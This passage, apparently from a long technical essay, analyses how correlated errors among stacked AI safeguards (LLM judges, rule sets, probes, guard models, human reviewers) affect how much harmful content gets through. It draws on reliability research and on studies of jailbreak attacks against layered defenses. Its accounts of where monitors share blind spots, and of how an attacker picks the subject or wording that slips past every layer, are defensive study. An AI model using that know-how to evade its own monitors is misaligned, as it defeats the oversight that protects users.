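The any-flag pair in the bottom row misses less than a quarter as many harmful requests as the pair in the top row. A developer who knew only each candidate's overall miss rate couldn't choose between them. Littlewood and Strigini therefore urge testers to report results for each type of attack, and complain that the few published evaluations of intrusion detectors often gave only averages.

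Littlewood, Popov and colleagues admit that a negative covariance may be unlikely for programs that do the same job. They think it more plausible for methods of detection, which can target different kinds of fault. AI safeguards are methods of detection. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* shows that even if the covariance isn't negative, Eckhardt and Lee's case of identical processes is the worst that can occur.

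### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they wouldn't filter out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a trusted 28th program.

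Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Programmers who worked separately still wrote programs that failed on the same tests. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 of the million tests, and one of the California programs, written by someone who had never met the Virginia programmer, failed on all 323 too. The California program failed on only 936 tests in total, so if the failures had been independent, we would expect less than one failure in common.

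The faults behind these failures show why overlap is hard to predict from a list of shared mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't quite true when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Another mistake was forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. It made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which were among the 231.

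Knight and Leveson cautioned that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, that most of the students had little professional experience, and that the result might not extend to other problems. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and they responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that pairs of the programs failed together far less often than the average program failed alone, so the result was not a case against having a second version. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again, now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

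### The beta factor

The difficulty model needs a miss probability for every item, or at least for every type of item. Engineers who don't have that information often use the beta factor, the measure of shared failure that designers of plant shutdown systems apply to their sensors. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes how it splits a component's failures into a share $\beta$ that comes from common causes and a share $1-\beta$ that strikes the component alone. If common causes defeat both layers at once, two layers with miss rate $p$ have

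$$\text{joint miss rate}\approx\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of harmful items, and a fifth of each monitor's misses have a common cause that makes the other miss the same item. Both monitors then miss 1% of harmful items because of common causes and another 0.16% by coincidence. The total of 1.16% is more than four times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. Halving the common-cause misses would lower the total to 0.66%, while halving the misses specific to each monitor would lower it only to 1.04%.

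The model is crude because it assumes that a cause either defeats every layer or contributes nothing to the overlap. It also can't describe layers that cover each other's weaknesses, since $\beta$ can't be negative. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the model to software in control systems in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. They stress that a shared cause isn't enough for two components to fail together. Something must also couple them, so that the cause acts on both at the same time. The cosine mistake had a shared cause but very little coupling, because a test that exposed it in one program seldom exposed it in another.

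Common-cause failures also differ from cascading failures, where the failure of one component leads to the failure of the next. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote a definition that excludes cascades. In an escalation chain, if a log counted every harmful conversation the first layer failed to pass on as a miss by both layers, the layers would look strongly correlated even if the second would have caught those conversations.

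### Three ways to make layers differ

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches to making layers fail on different items:

- Separation means keeping the layers apart, for example with separate teams or separate power supplies. The best a designer can hope for is independence, and even that is unlikely because the layers still receive the same inputs.
- Forced diversity means requiring the layers to work differently, for example by using different algorithms, in the hope that they will find different items hard.
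- Tailored diversity means finding out what each layer is bad at and choosing the others to be good at it. For example, an engineer might pair two devices that are most reliable at different temperatures.

AI layers often share a base model, training data, a written policy or an input. The table shows how each approach might apply in those cases.

| What the layers share | Separation | Forced diversity | Tailored diversity |
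|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Build the second layer on another developer's model | Use a different kind of detector, such as fixed rules | Pick the model that does best on the first layer's known misses |
| Training data | Have separate teams collect the examples | Train one layer on real traffic and the other on invented examples | Train the second layer mainly on what the first one misses |
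| Written policy | Have separate teams turn the policy into instructions | Have one layer apply the policy's categories and the other estimate likely harm | Write the second layer's instructions for cases where the policy is vague |
| Input | Impossible while both layers read the same text | Show one layer the text and the other an agent's actions | Show the second layer the evidence that the first one lacked when it missed |

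Replacing the base model addresses only one source of correlation in the table. If the written policy wrongly treats a dangerous request as acceptable, two layers that follow the policy faithfully will both let the request through, whichever models they use. If the evidence of harm isn't in the conversation, no layer that reads only the conversation can find it. Yang used forced diversity by pairing a language-model judge with fixed rules, and the two layers missed the same actions about as often as they would if their errors were independent. This pairing changed the kind of detector, but both layers still examined the same proposed actions.

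Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Salako and Strigini mention that the makers of the Boeing 777 decided against diverse application software partly because isolating the teams would have hindered communication. Salako and Strigini see this as a trade-off with many possible compromises. For instance, correcting an error in the specification gives both teams something more in common but also removes a likely source of shared faults. Suppose two any-flag layers each miss 10% of harmful items, independently, so that 1% get past both. Correcting the policy that both teams work from halves each layer's miss rate but raises the error correlation from 0 to 0.1. Only about 0.7% now get past both, so the correction is worthwhile despite the higher correlation. Designers should try to reduce the joint miss rate, and lowering the correlation is only one way to do that.

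### How to build nested blind spots

Within an escalation chain, the designer wants the opposite for misses. Ideally, the first stage would lose only those harmful items that the second stage would have missed anyway. A developer could aim for this deliberately:

1. Run the second stage on a large collection of items that people have confirmed to be harmful.
2. Keep the ones it flags. These are the items that the first stage must not lose.
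3. Train the first stage on them, and lower its threshold until it passes on nearly all of them.
4. For harmless items, train the first stage on the true answers and not on the second stage's verdicts, so that it doesn't learn to copy the second stage's false alarms.

Suppose the first stage misses 4% of harmful items and the second misses 10%. If the second stage would also miss everything the first stage misses, the chain's miss rate stays at 10%. The first stage can ignore items the second would miss, which may make the first stage easier to train.

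This works only while the second stage stays the same. If the developer later replaces it with one that misses 3%, the first stage will still miss its 4%, including some items that the new second stage would have caught. The two stages therefore need to be retrained together. Such a pair is also unsuitable for reuse under the any-flag rule, for which nested blind spots are the worst case.

Designers can also create nesting through their choice of what each stage checks. Suppose the first stage checks whether a request concerns biology, and the second checks whether it seeks one of several listed kinds of dangerous biological help. Any request that meets the second test also meets the first. Li proved that if the stages' answers are always consistent with this relationship, the narrow stage misses every dangerous request that the broad stage misses. The correlation between their misses is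 then as high as the two miss rates allow.

### Does a shared model cause shared errors?

Li discovered the effect of nested labels by accident. In the original version of the intrusion-detection experiment, the second stage named the attack technique, and the two stages' errors had an average correlation of 0.78. Li found that in all 20,958 samples checked, the technique was another name for the broad category that the first stage had to identify, so the second stage repeated the first stage's task. After Li gave the second stage a separate task, telling apart different tools for the same kind of attack, the average correlation dropped to 0.30.

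The same problem could arise in tests of AI safeguards. If a tester derives the correct answers for one layer from the correct answers for another, the layers' errors may coincide because of the answer key. The tester couldn't tell from the result how the layers behave on separate tasks.

With the corrected labels, Li tested whether the remaining correlation came from using the same model for both stages. Li used six open-weight language models and paired their results in three ways. In same-model pairs, one model did both stages. In cross-model pairs, a different model did each stage on the same network traffic. In shuffled pairs, one model did both stages, but Li shuffled the second stage's results so that they no longer lined up with the first stage's results for the same traffic.

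| Dataset | Same model | Different models | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.013 | 0.028 | −0.004 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.513 | 0.509 | 0.006 |

(The 0.513 differs from the average of 0.583 in Li's main results because Li divided the data differently.) On the second dataset, using a different model for the second stage left the correlation almost unchanged, while shuffling removed it. The difficulty model predicts this pattern if some traffic is hard for every model at both stages. Li had concluded from the same test with the faulty labels that sharing a model did add correlation.

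The evidence against a shared-model effect is weaker than the nearly equal correlations suggest. On the second dataset, Li estimated that sharing a model added 0.0002 to the covariance, with a 95% interval from −0.0057 to 0.0053. The total covariance was about 0.018, so sharing a model could still account for almost 30% of it. Li had also trained all six models for these tasks on the same data, which could have caused correlation even in the cross-model pairs. The correlation ranged from 0.145 for one size of Alibaba's Qwen-3 model to 0.780 for a smaller size, so difficulty depends on the model as well as the traffic.

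Li's stages classified recorded network traffic, not requests from people trying to deceive them. Finding out whether replacing the base model helps real AI safeguards requires measuring correlations on those safeguards. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that two models from different companies will miss different things.

### When an attacker chooses the item

So far, we have assumed that harmful items arrive in fixed proportions. But an attacker can choose what to send, and will prefer whatever is most likely to get through. Suppose an attacker in the cybersecurity and biology example would be satisfied with either subject and knows which one the layers handle worse.

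| Layer B misses | Any-flag: average request | Any-flag: attacker's choice | All-flag: average request | All-flag: attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% of cybersecurity, 2% of biology | 1.64% | 3.24% | 18.36% | 32.76% |
| 10% of each | 1% | 1.8% | 19% | 26.2% |
| 2% of cybersecurity, 18% of biology | 0.36% | 0.36% | 19.64% | 19.64% |

Complementary layers help an any-flag pair even more when an attacker chooses the subject. A chain whose layers are both weak on cybersecurity did slightly better on average, but it is the worst of the three against such an attacker (last column). Its layers miss different cybersecurity requests, and the attacker can exploit either set of misses. If layer B missed exactly the same cybersecurity requests as layer A, the chain would miss 18% of requests in that subject instead of 32.76%. Sharing a weak subject therefore doesn't give a chain the benefit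 of layers that miss the same individual requests.

An attacker who can choose the exact wording has even more freedom. If each layer always gives the same verdict on the same item, average miss rates no longer matter. An any-flag stack then stops every item only if no item lies in every layer's blind spot, though with three or more layers, any two blind spots may overlap. A chain stops every item only if no stage has a blind spot at all, because an item that any one stage misses gets through.

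When complete protection isn't possible, the size of the overlap or union of the layers' blind spots affects how long an attacker has to search. Suppose an attacker tries variations at random and each of two layers misses 10% of them. In a chain, the first success takes about five attempts on average if the blind spots are separate and ten if they are identical. An any-flag pair takes about 100 attempts to beat if its errors are independent, and can't be beaten with these variations if its blind spots don't overlap. A skilled attacker learns from each attempt, so will need fewer attempts than these averages suggest. The averages matter most when something else, such as an account ban, limits the number of attempts.

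Littlewood and Strigini argue that it still makes sense to use probabilities when nothing about an attack is random. The attacker may know exactly what they are doing, but the defender doesn't know who will attack next, when, or how, and the attacker is uncertain about the defences. Probabilities describe that uncertainty, just as they describe uncertainty about when a program that always fails on certain inputs will next receive one. Even imprecise probabilities can be useful, because a comparison such as "design A will last longer than design B" can hold for a wide range of values. Writing the probabilities down also lets other people challenge the assumptions behind them.

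Their approach can even guarantee a limit on missed attacks, whichever type the attacker prefers. Whatever the correlation, an any-flag pair misses no larger share of any type than the layer that is better at catching that type. This limit is 2% for both subjects with the complementary layers in the bottom row, but 18% for cybersecurity when both layers are weak on it. The guarantee applies to the average request within each subject, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a wording that fools both layers.

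Littlewood and Strigini accept that some attackers are much easier to predict than others. Mass vandalism produces plenty of data, but extrapolating from it to a single attack by a hostile government is nearly impossible. They also note that once someone finds a hole, others may exploit it intensively until the defender closes it. In that case, the time until the first success is a better measure of security than the share of attacks that succeed.

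In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that a capable enough adversary can get past every layer below a certain strength with little extra effort, so one very secure layer may be worth more than many weak ones. A reader compared weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank. Another replied that safety engineers add barriers because even good ones sometimes fail, and that this doesn't excuse building weak ones. OscarD answered that a limited budget still forces a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones.

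This objection fits within the difficulty model, since the attacker's skill is part of what makes an item hard. Suppose one attacker in 20 is highly skilled. A weak layer stops 99% of ordinary attackers but only 10% of skilled ones, so it misses 5.45% of attackers overall. If the layers' errors are independent for any given attacker, five weak layers together let through 2.95% of attackers, nearly all of them skilled. Multiplying the five overall miss rates would instead give about one in two million. A single better layer that stops 99% of ordinary attackers and 70% of skilled ones lets through 2.45%, fewer than the five weak layers together.

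Adding one weak layer to the better one reduces the total to 1.36%, so the weak layer is still useful. But most of that reduction comes from stopping ordinary attackers. The share of skilled attackers who succeed falls only from 30% to 27%. To lower it much further, the developer would need a second layer that skilled attackers also find hard to beat.

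## How correlated are the errors of real AI safeguards?

Two language models that judge the same actions tend to miss the same harmful ones, while a language model and a set of fixed rules can miss largely different ones. This result, the clearest so far on real AI safeguards, comes from Yang's tests of layers that check actions an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting a database or uploading a password.

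### Judges and rules on the same actions

One of Yang's layers is a set of 174 rules that each check the action's text for a pattern. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each layer can allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human reviewer.

The first section's example from these data counted a referral as a catch. That is fair only if a reviewer is available and decides correctly, and Yang's experiment had no reviewers. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which missed 8 of the 560 harmful actions if referrals count as catches and 55 if they count as misses. The next table counts them as misses. Its last two columns show how many actions would get past an escalation chain of the same two layers. Yang didn't run any chains, but these figures can be calculated from each layer's misses and the overlap.

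| Pair | Both miss (any-flag) | If independent | At least one misses (chain) | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8 | 102 | 129 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 52 | 15 | 131 | 168 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 12 | 115 | 156 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 6 | 89 | 110 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 11 | 140 | 143 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8 | 132 | 131 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 15 | 171 | 170 |

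Every pair of judges jointly missed at least three times as many actions as they would have if their errors were independent. Correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 between judges and from −0.03 to 0.05 between the rules and each judge.

Haiku and the rules are almost equally accurate, with 76 and 78 misses, so swapping one for the other nearly isolates the effect of overlap. Replacing Haiku with the rules in an any-flag pair with Opus cuts the misses from 35 to 7. In a chain with Opus, the same replacement raises them from 102 to 132.

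Yang also converts each joint miss rate $q$ into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

$$n=\frac{\ln q}{\ln g}$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Haiku and Opus jointly missed 6.25% of the actions, and their $g$ is about 12.2%, so together they were worth about 1.3 independent layers. Each pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules paired with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

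Adding judges helped surprisingly little. If the four judges' errors were independent, we would expect all four to miss the same action about once in 3,600 harmful actions. They actually all missed 19 of the 560, or about one in 29. Adding the rules reduced the number missed to 2.

A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to what it added. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud computing, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But every group of three judges already caught all the cases that the pack newly caught, so the rules' remaining misses overlapped more with the judges' than before.

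There are good reasons to doubt that the near-zero correlations hold for rules and judges in general. The rules' developers tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after seeing another. On the third, which covers cloud systems and other subjects that the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions. Yang also tested the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from another team. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407 each. On a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence, the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. A judge's errors therefore overlapped less with the rules' errors than with another judge's, but they were still far from independent of the rules' errors.

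No one adapted the actions to get past the layers. An attacker who knew the rules could write actions that match none of them, leaving only the judges to catch those actions.

### A first look at shared false alarms

Almost all of Yang's results concern misses, but one concerns false alarms. It involves a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, which Yang ran on two of the three collections. On 246 harmless actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms. Six were on the same actions, compared with about one expected if the false alarms were independent. The correlation was 0.31 for their false alarms but only 0.06 for their misses.

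These correlations suit an any-flag pair. Together, the two layers would wrongly flag 28 harmless actions, compared with about 33 if their false alarms were independent. An escalation chain would work better with the opposite correlations. With these, the DeepSeek judge would fail to clear six of the rules' 17 false alarms, and the chain would get little help from overlapping misses.

All six shared false alarms were harmless commands that look like data theft or network probing. The rules shared at most one false alarm with each of the other four judges. Yang doesn't build on the finding because it rests on only six cases.

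### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied a more varied stack under attack. Their seven safeguards protect a chatbot and follow the any-flag rule:

- two filters that look for unusual text in the prompt
- two probes, which read the chatbot's activations at a middle layer and an early layer
- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers
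- a system prompt that encourages the chatbot to refuse harmful requests
- a wrapper that gives the chatbot several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer of the majority type (refusing or complying)

The main chatbot was Vicuna-7B, which is relatively easy to talk into giving harmful answers. A repeat of the work used Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more often. Both are small open models from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about the models that companies now deploy.

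An automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, and a language model graded whether the answers were harmful. An attack therefore succeeded only if it passed the safeguard and the chatbot complied. The chatbot's own refusals affect every correlation in the study, because they act as an extra layer that any two safeguards share.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that people often confuse, which they call *estimands*:

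| Estimand | What the attacker does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Writes a different prompt for each safeguard | Whether the same requests succeed against both |
| Shared failure | Sends both safeguards the same prompt | The overlap $q$ in the joint miss rate formula |
| Whole-stack failure | Attacks all the safeguards at once | What gets through the deployed stack |

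Shared vulnerability can be high even if shared failure is low. For example, two safeguards might each be beatable on a request for malware, but only with prompts that the other would catch.

The seven safeguards form 21 pairs. On Vicuna, the 15 pairs without the guard model had shared-vulnerability correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These are not strong evidence of common blind spots, because correlations were similar without any safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack repeatedly against the unprotected chatbot, the successes of one run correlated with those of another at 0.62 on average. Only five pairs exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, and the baseline itself varied by 0.094 between runs.

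Most of the correlation came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, as the difficulty model predicts. Adjusting for each request's success rate against the unprotected chatbot removed 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs. The safeguards are not independent, but the experiment can't establish that any particular pairing of mechanisms causes the correlation.

The test of shared failure sent the same 800 prompts to every safeguard. One filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so the chatbot's answers came through unchanged and the correlation between the two was exactly 1, as it would be for any two safeguards that did nothing. Four of the seven safeguards passed on the chatbot's own answer to at least 96% of the prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in such tests, so that inactive safeguards aren't mistaken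 for safeguards with a common weakness.

### Why a layer that never fails has no correlation

The guard model caused the opposite problem because it blocked 786 of the 800 prompts. Rearranging the formula for the joint miss rate shows what happens as a layer's misses become rare:

$$r=\frac{q-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

If the first layer never misses, $p_1$ and $q$ are both zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The correlation is undefined because it describes which items a layer fails on, and this layer fails on none. It is also undefined if a layer misses everything, and the correlation between false alarms is undefined if a layer raises none.

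When a layer misses very few items, a single item can greatly change the correlation between its errors and another layer's. Suppose one layer misses 1 of 100 items and another misses 15 of the same 100. The correlation is 0.24 if both layers miss that one item and −0.04 if only the first layer does.

Llama-2 presented a similar problem. All 21 pairs had defined correlations, but the guard let only about 1% of attacks succeed, and the correlations between its results on repeated runs were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. The other safeguards were also hard to assess because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests even without any protection. The baseline correlation was 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17 for the three pairs of runs, which varied too much for any pair of safeguards to stand out. This kind of study works best on weak safeguards, which developers have the least reason to rely on.

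The correlation can also be low when every failure of one layer is also a failure of the other. On the 800 shared prompts, harmful answers got past the guard model 1.4% of the time and came from the unprotected chatbot 73.5% of the time. The correlation between the two was 0.071, the highest value possible at those rates. Every guard failure was also a chatbot failure, because a harmful answer can get past the guard only if the chatbot produces one.

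### What happened when the safeguards were combined

On Vicuna, the attack succeeded between 65% and 75% of the time against each of the six safeguards other than the guard model. The next table compares three ways of estimating how often it would get past all six.

| Method | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six success rates | 14% |
| Count the requests that succeeded against all six separately | 47% |
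| Attack the six together | 57% |

Multiplying the rates works badly partly because each rate already includes the chatbot's own refusals, so that layer is counted six times. The second method allows for requests that are easy everywhere, but it was still too optimistic. The strongest of the six safeguards let 65% of attacks through on its own, and adding the other five stopped only about another 7% of attacks. Four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair.

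They attribute the gap between the last two rows to interactions between the safeguards. Random variation between runs of the attack could explain much of it, at least for the pairs. If an attack succeeds 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, it would succeed twice in a row on only about 67% of requests. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to stop an extra 7% of attacks if someone tested them separately and counted only the requests on which the attack succeeded both times. The gaps for the four pairs were between 7 and 9 percentage points.

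The ordering was the same on Llama-2. The number of requests that succeeded against each of the six defenses separately predicted a 1.3% success rate against all six combined, but the actual rate was 6.3%. With the guard model included, none of 300 attacks got through on Llama-2 and 2.3% did on Vicuna, where the guard alone had let through 3%. The guard was weaker against a different attack method, which got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search budget.

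Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured false alarms, using 100 harmless requests to Vicuna. With a single safeguard in place, refusal rates ranged from 8% to 39%. At least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal for 60 of the requests, compared with the 81 expected if the false alarms were independent. This overlap helps under the any-flag rule because fewer harmless requests are refused.

The chatbot's own refusals may account for most of this overlap. Vicuna refuses 8 of the 100 requests with no safeguard. If every safeguard's count includes those 8, and the refusals that the safeguards add are independent of each other, about 68 requests would be refused, not 81. The remaining gap between 68 and the actual count of 60 is modest for a sample of 100.

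Running the seven safeguards together cancelled the benefit anyway. The combined stack refused 83 of the requests, including 23 that no single safeguard had made the chatbot refuse. Nobody was attacking and the result was identical in all three runs, so luck in an attack can't explain this. Two of the safeguards change the chatbot's instructions or prompts, and combining them seems to make it refuse more. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, which were chosen because chatbots often wrongly refuse them.

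The joint miss rate formula assumes that each layer gives the same verdict in the stack as it does alone. This assumption is reasonable for filters that only read and block, but not for safeguards that change what other layers receive.

### Why a probe complements a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues offer evidence about how to choose a second layer. Their Haiku-based classifier let fewer attacks through when combined with a probe than when combined with a smaller text classifier (see the section on mixed pipelines). Of the two, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of the Haiku-based classifier.

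All three learned from the same kind of training data, so separate data can't explain the weaker agreement. The two text classifiers are both language models that read the exchange from outside, while the probe reads the activations of the model that is writing the answer. Answering a disguised question requires decoding it, so those activations may contain the question's meaning even when a smaller model can't decode the disguise. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

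The agreement was also between the classifiers' rankings of attempted jailbreaks, not their errors. Two classifiers can rank the obvious attacks quite differently and still miss the same subtle ones. The stronger evidence is that, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the combination worked better, so its advantage didn't come from raising more false alarms. This result applies to adding the classifiers' scores, not to the any-flag or all-flag rule.

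The probe also needs much less computation than a separate classifier. On one open model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. They compare four complete systems, measuring each one's computation on a scale where the oldest system is 100.

| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
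|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then Haiku-based classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku-based classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it extracts detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

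The saving is far more certain than the gain in security. Testers found one serious jailbreak against the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous cascade's rate, we would expect 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The final system also refused slightly more live traffic than the previous cascade. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. This is weak evidence that the layers raise different false alarms, but they didn't count how many false alarms the layers shared.

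### Three second opinions on the same missed inputs

How much the second layer adds to an any-flag pair depends on how many of the first layer's misses it catches. Leong (2026) measured this directly in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The study started with 100 harmful prompts that an automated attack had altered to fool one safety classifier, built on a small language model called DeBERTa. The classifier scored 49 of the altered prompts as safe.

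Leong then ran three other classifiers on those 49. Each raised an alarm if its score differed from the DeBERTa classifier's by more than it did on 95% of clean inputs, so each has a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The ranges in the table are the limits these rates imply for combinations that raise an alarm when any classifier in them does.

| Classifiers that can raise the alarm | Missed inputs caught, of 49 | False alarms on clean inputs |
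|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37 | about 5% |
| Text-Moderation | 46 | about 5% |
| Text-Moderation and Llama Guard 3 | 48 | 5% to 10% |
| Those two and ShieldGemma | 48 | 5% to 15% |

The third classifier caught nothing new, but it could still add false alarms. If the false alarms were independent, the combined rate would be 9.75% for two classifiers and 14.3% for three. The true rates may be lower, because every alarm compares a classifier with the same DeBERTa score, so one odd score could set off all three. Leong didn't measure the combined rate. To keep it at 5%, a developer would have to raise each classifier's threshold, which could mean catching fewer attacks, so 48 of 49 is a best case.

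Text-Moderation missed 3 of the 49 inputs and Llama Guard 3 missed 12. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same input 0.7 times on average, and this happened once. That is consistent with independence, but with so few misses it is also consistent with many other patterns.

Text-Moderation worked best as a second check even though it has the same architecture as the classifier under attack. The attack was tuned to one model's weaknesses, and a differently trained model of the same design apparently didn't share them. But in a separate experiment with two closely related classifiers, an attack tuned against both got past them both on 6 of the 13 prompts that each had originally flagged.

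These alarms also depend on disagreement, so they can't replace ordinary flags. On 50 prompts that two classifiers both recognised as harmful, the disagreement alarm went off only once.

### Do different vendors or more capable models help?

Yang's data suggest that using a second judge from another company reduces shared misses a little at most. By the stricter count of misses, correlations were between 0.45 and 0.60 for pairs of Claude judges and between 0.33 and 0.41 for GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge. But the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model's exact version or settings, so the difference may not come from the vendor.

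Yang recorded the DeepSeek judge's version on every call. That judge's errors had correlations between 0.40 and 0.50 with those of the other four judges, and the highest was with GPT-5.5. After adjusting for the judges' different miss rates, Yang found no advantage from mixing vendors among the pairs with reliable records.

Broader studies of language models also find correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

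The 60% figure can't be used in the formulas for stacked layers. It measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, but the joint miss rate depends on how often both are wrong. Two models can pick different wrong answers to a four-option question, whereas two safety layers that both miss a harmful item always agree, because a layer can only flag an item or not.

Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, adjusted for each model's accuracy. They found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. A monitor that checks a model similar to itself may therefore share that model's blind spots and rate its work too generously.

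More similar mistakes between layers don't necessarily make a stack worse, as the corrected policy example showed. If two judges' miss rates fall from 10% to 3% while their error correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5, their joint miss rate still falls from 3.7% to 1.5%, though not to the 0.09% that multiplying their miss rates would give.

A newer model isn't always a better judge, either. When Yang repeated the tests with fixed model versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions, while the newer Sonnet 5 had missed 95, counting referrals as catches. The older model also wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for the newer one, so the two seem to have different thresholds for flagging an action. Miss rates changed a great deal with the fixed versions, but the split between rules and judges remained, and the correlations between judges still ranged from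 0.34 to 0.58 by the stricter count.

### What the studies measured and what they left out

There is now fairly good evidence about shared misses under the any-flag rule, but little about shared false alarms, apart from Zanolini's work on payment-approval monitors. None of the studies in the table measured how many harmful items the first stage of a chain missed that the second would have caught. Google DeepMind's figures for its Gemini cascade don't show this either, because they give separate miss rates for the probe and the language model but not how often both miss the same item.

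| Study | Shared misses | Shared false alarms | Escalation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Yes, for every pair, with no attacker adapting to the layers | Only for the rules with each judge | Not run, but the overlap gives its miss rate |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Yes, with an attacker, but mixed with the chatbot's own refusals | For the whole stack, mixed with the chatbot's own refusals | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No, only how far the classifiers' rankings agree | No, only total refusals | Run on live traffic, without a count of what the second stage could have saved |
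| Leong | Yes, on 49 inputs that another classifier had missed | No, only limits on the combined rate | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No, only agreement between wrong answers | No | No |
| Goel and colleagues | No, only the similarity of models' mistakes | No | No |

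## What does human review add when the reviewer sees the machine's verdict?

A reviewer who knows that a monitor flagged a request may judge it differently from one who doesn't. Two layers can err together because they share a model or an item is hard, but also because a human reviewer in the second layer copies the first layer's verdict. Designers have some control over this because they choose which items reviewers read and whether they see the machine's verdict.

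### Confirming flags, checking a sample and hearing appeals

Take the earlier example of a monitor that flags 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and a reviewer who recognises 90% of the harmful requests they read, and add false alarms. The monitor also reads a million harmless requests and flags 10,000 of them. The reviewer, when ignoring the monitor's verdict, wrongly condemns 10% of harmless requests. The reviewer could do any of three jobs:

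- confirm the monitor's flags
- check a random 5% of the requests that the monitor let pass, without seeing its verdict, and block any that look harmful
- hear appeals against the monitor's flags (assume that half of the harmful users appeal, but only a tenth of the harmless ones)

| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one who always agrees with the monitor | 900 | 10,000 |
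| Independent, confirming flags | 810 | 1,000 |
| Independent, checking a sample | about 905 | 14,950 |
| Independent, hearing appeals | 855 | 9,100 |

A reviewer who always agrees with the monitor adds nothing in any of the three jobs. If the reviewer defers only partly, each result moves part of the way back to the top row.

For a confirmer, deference reduces misses and increases false alarms. If the reviewer upholds a share $\delta$ of flags without thinking and judges the rest independently, then

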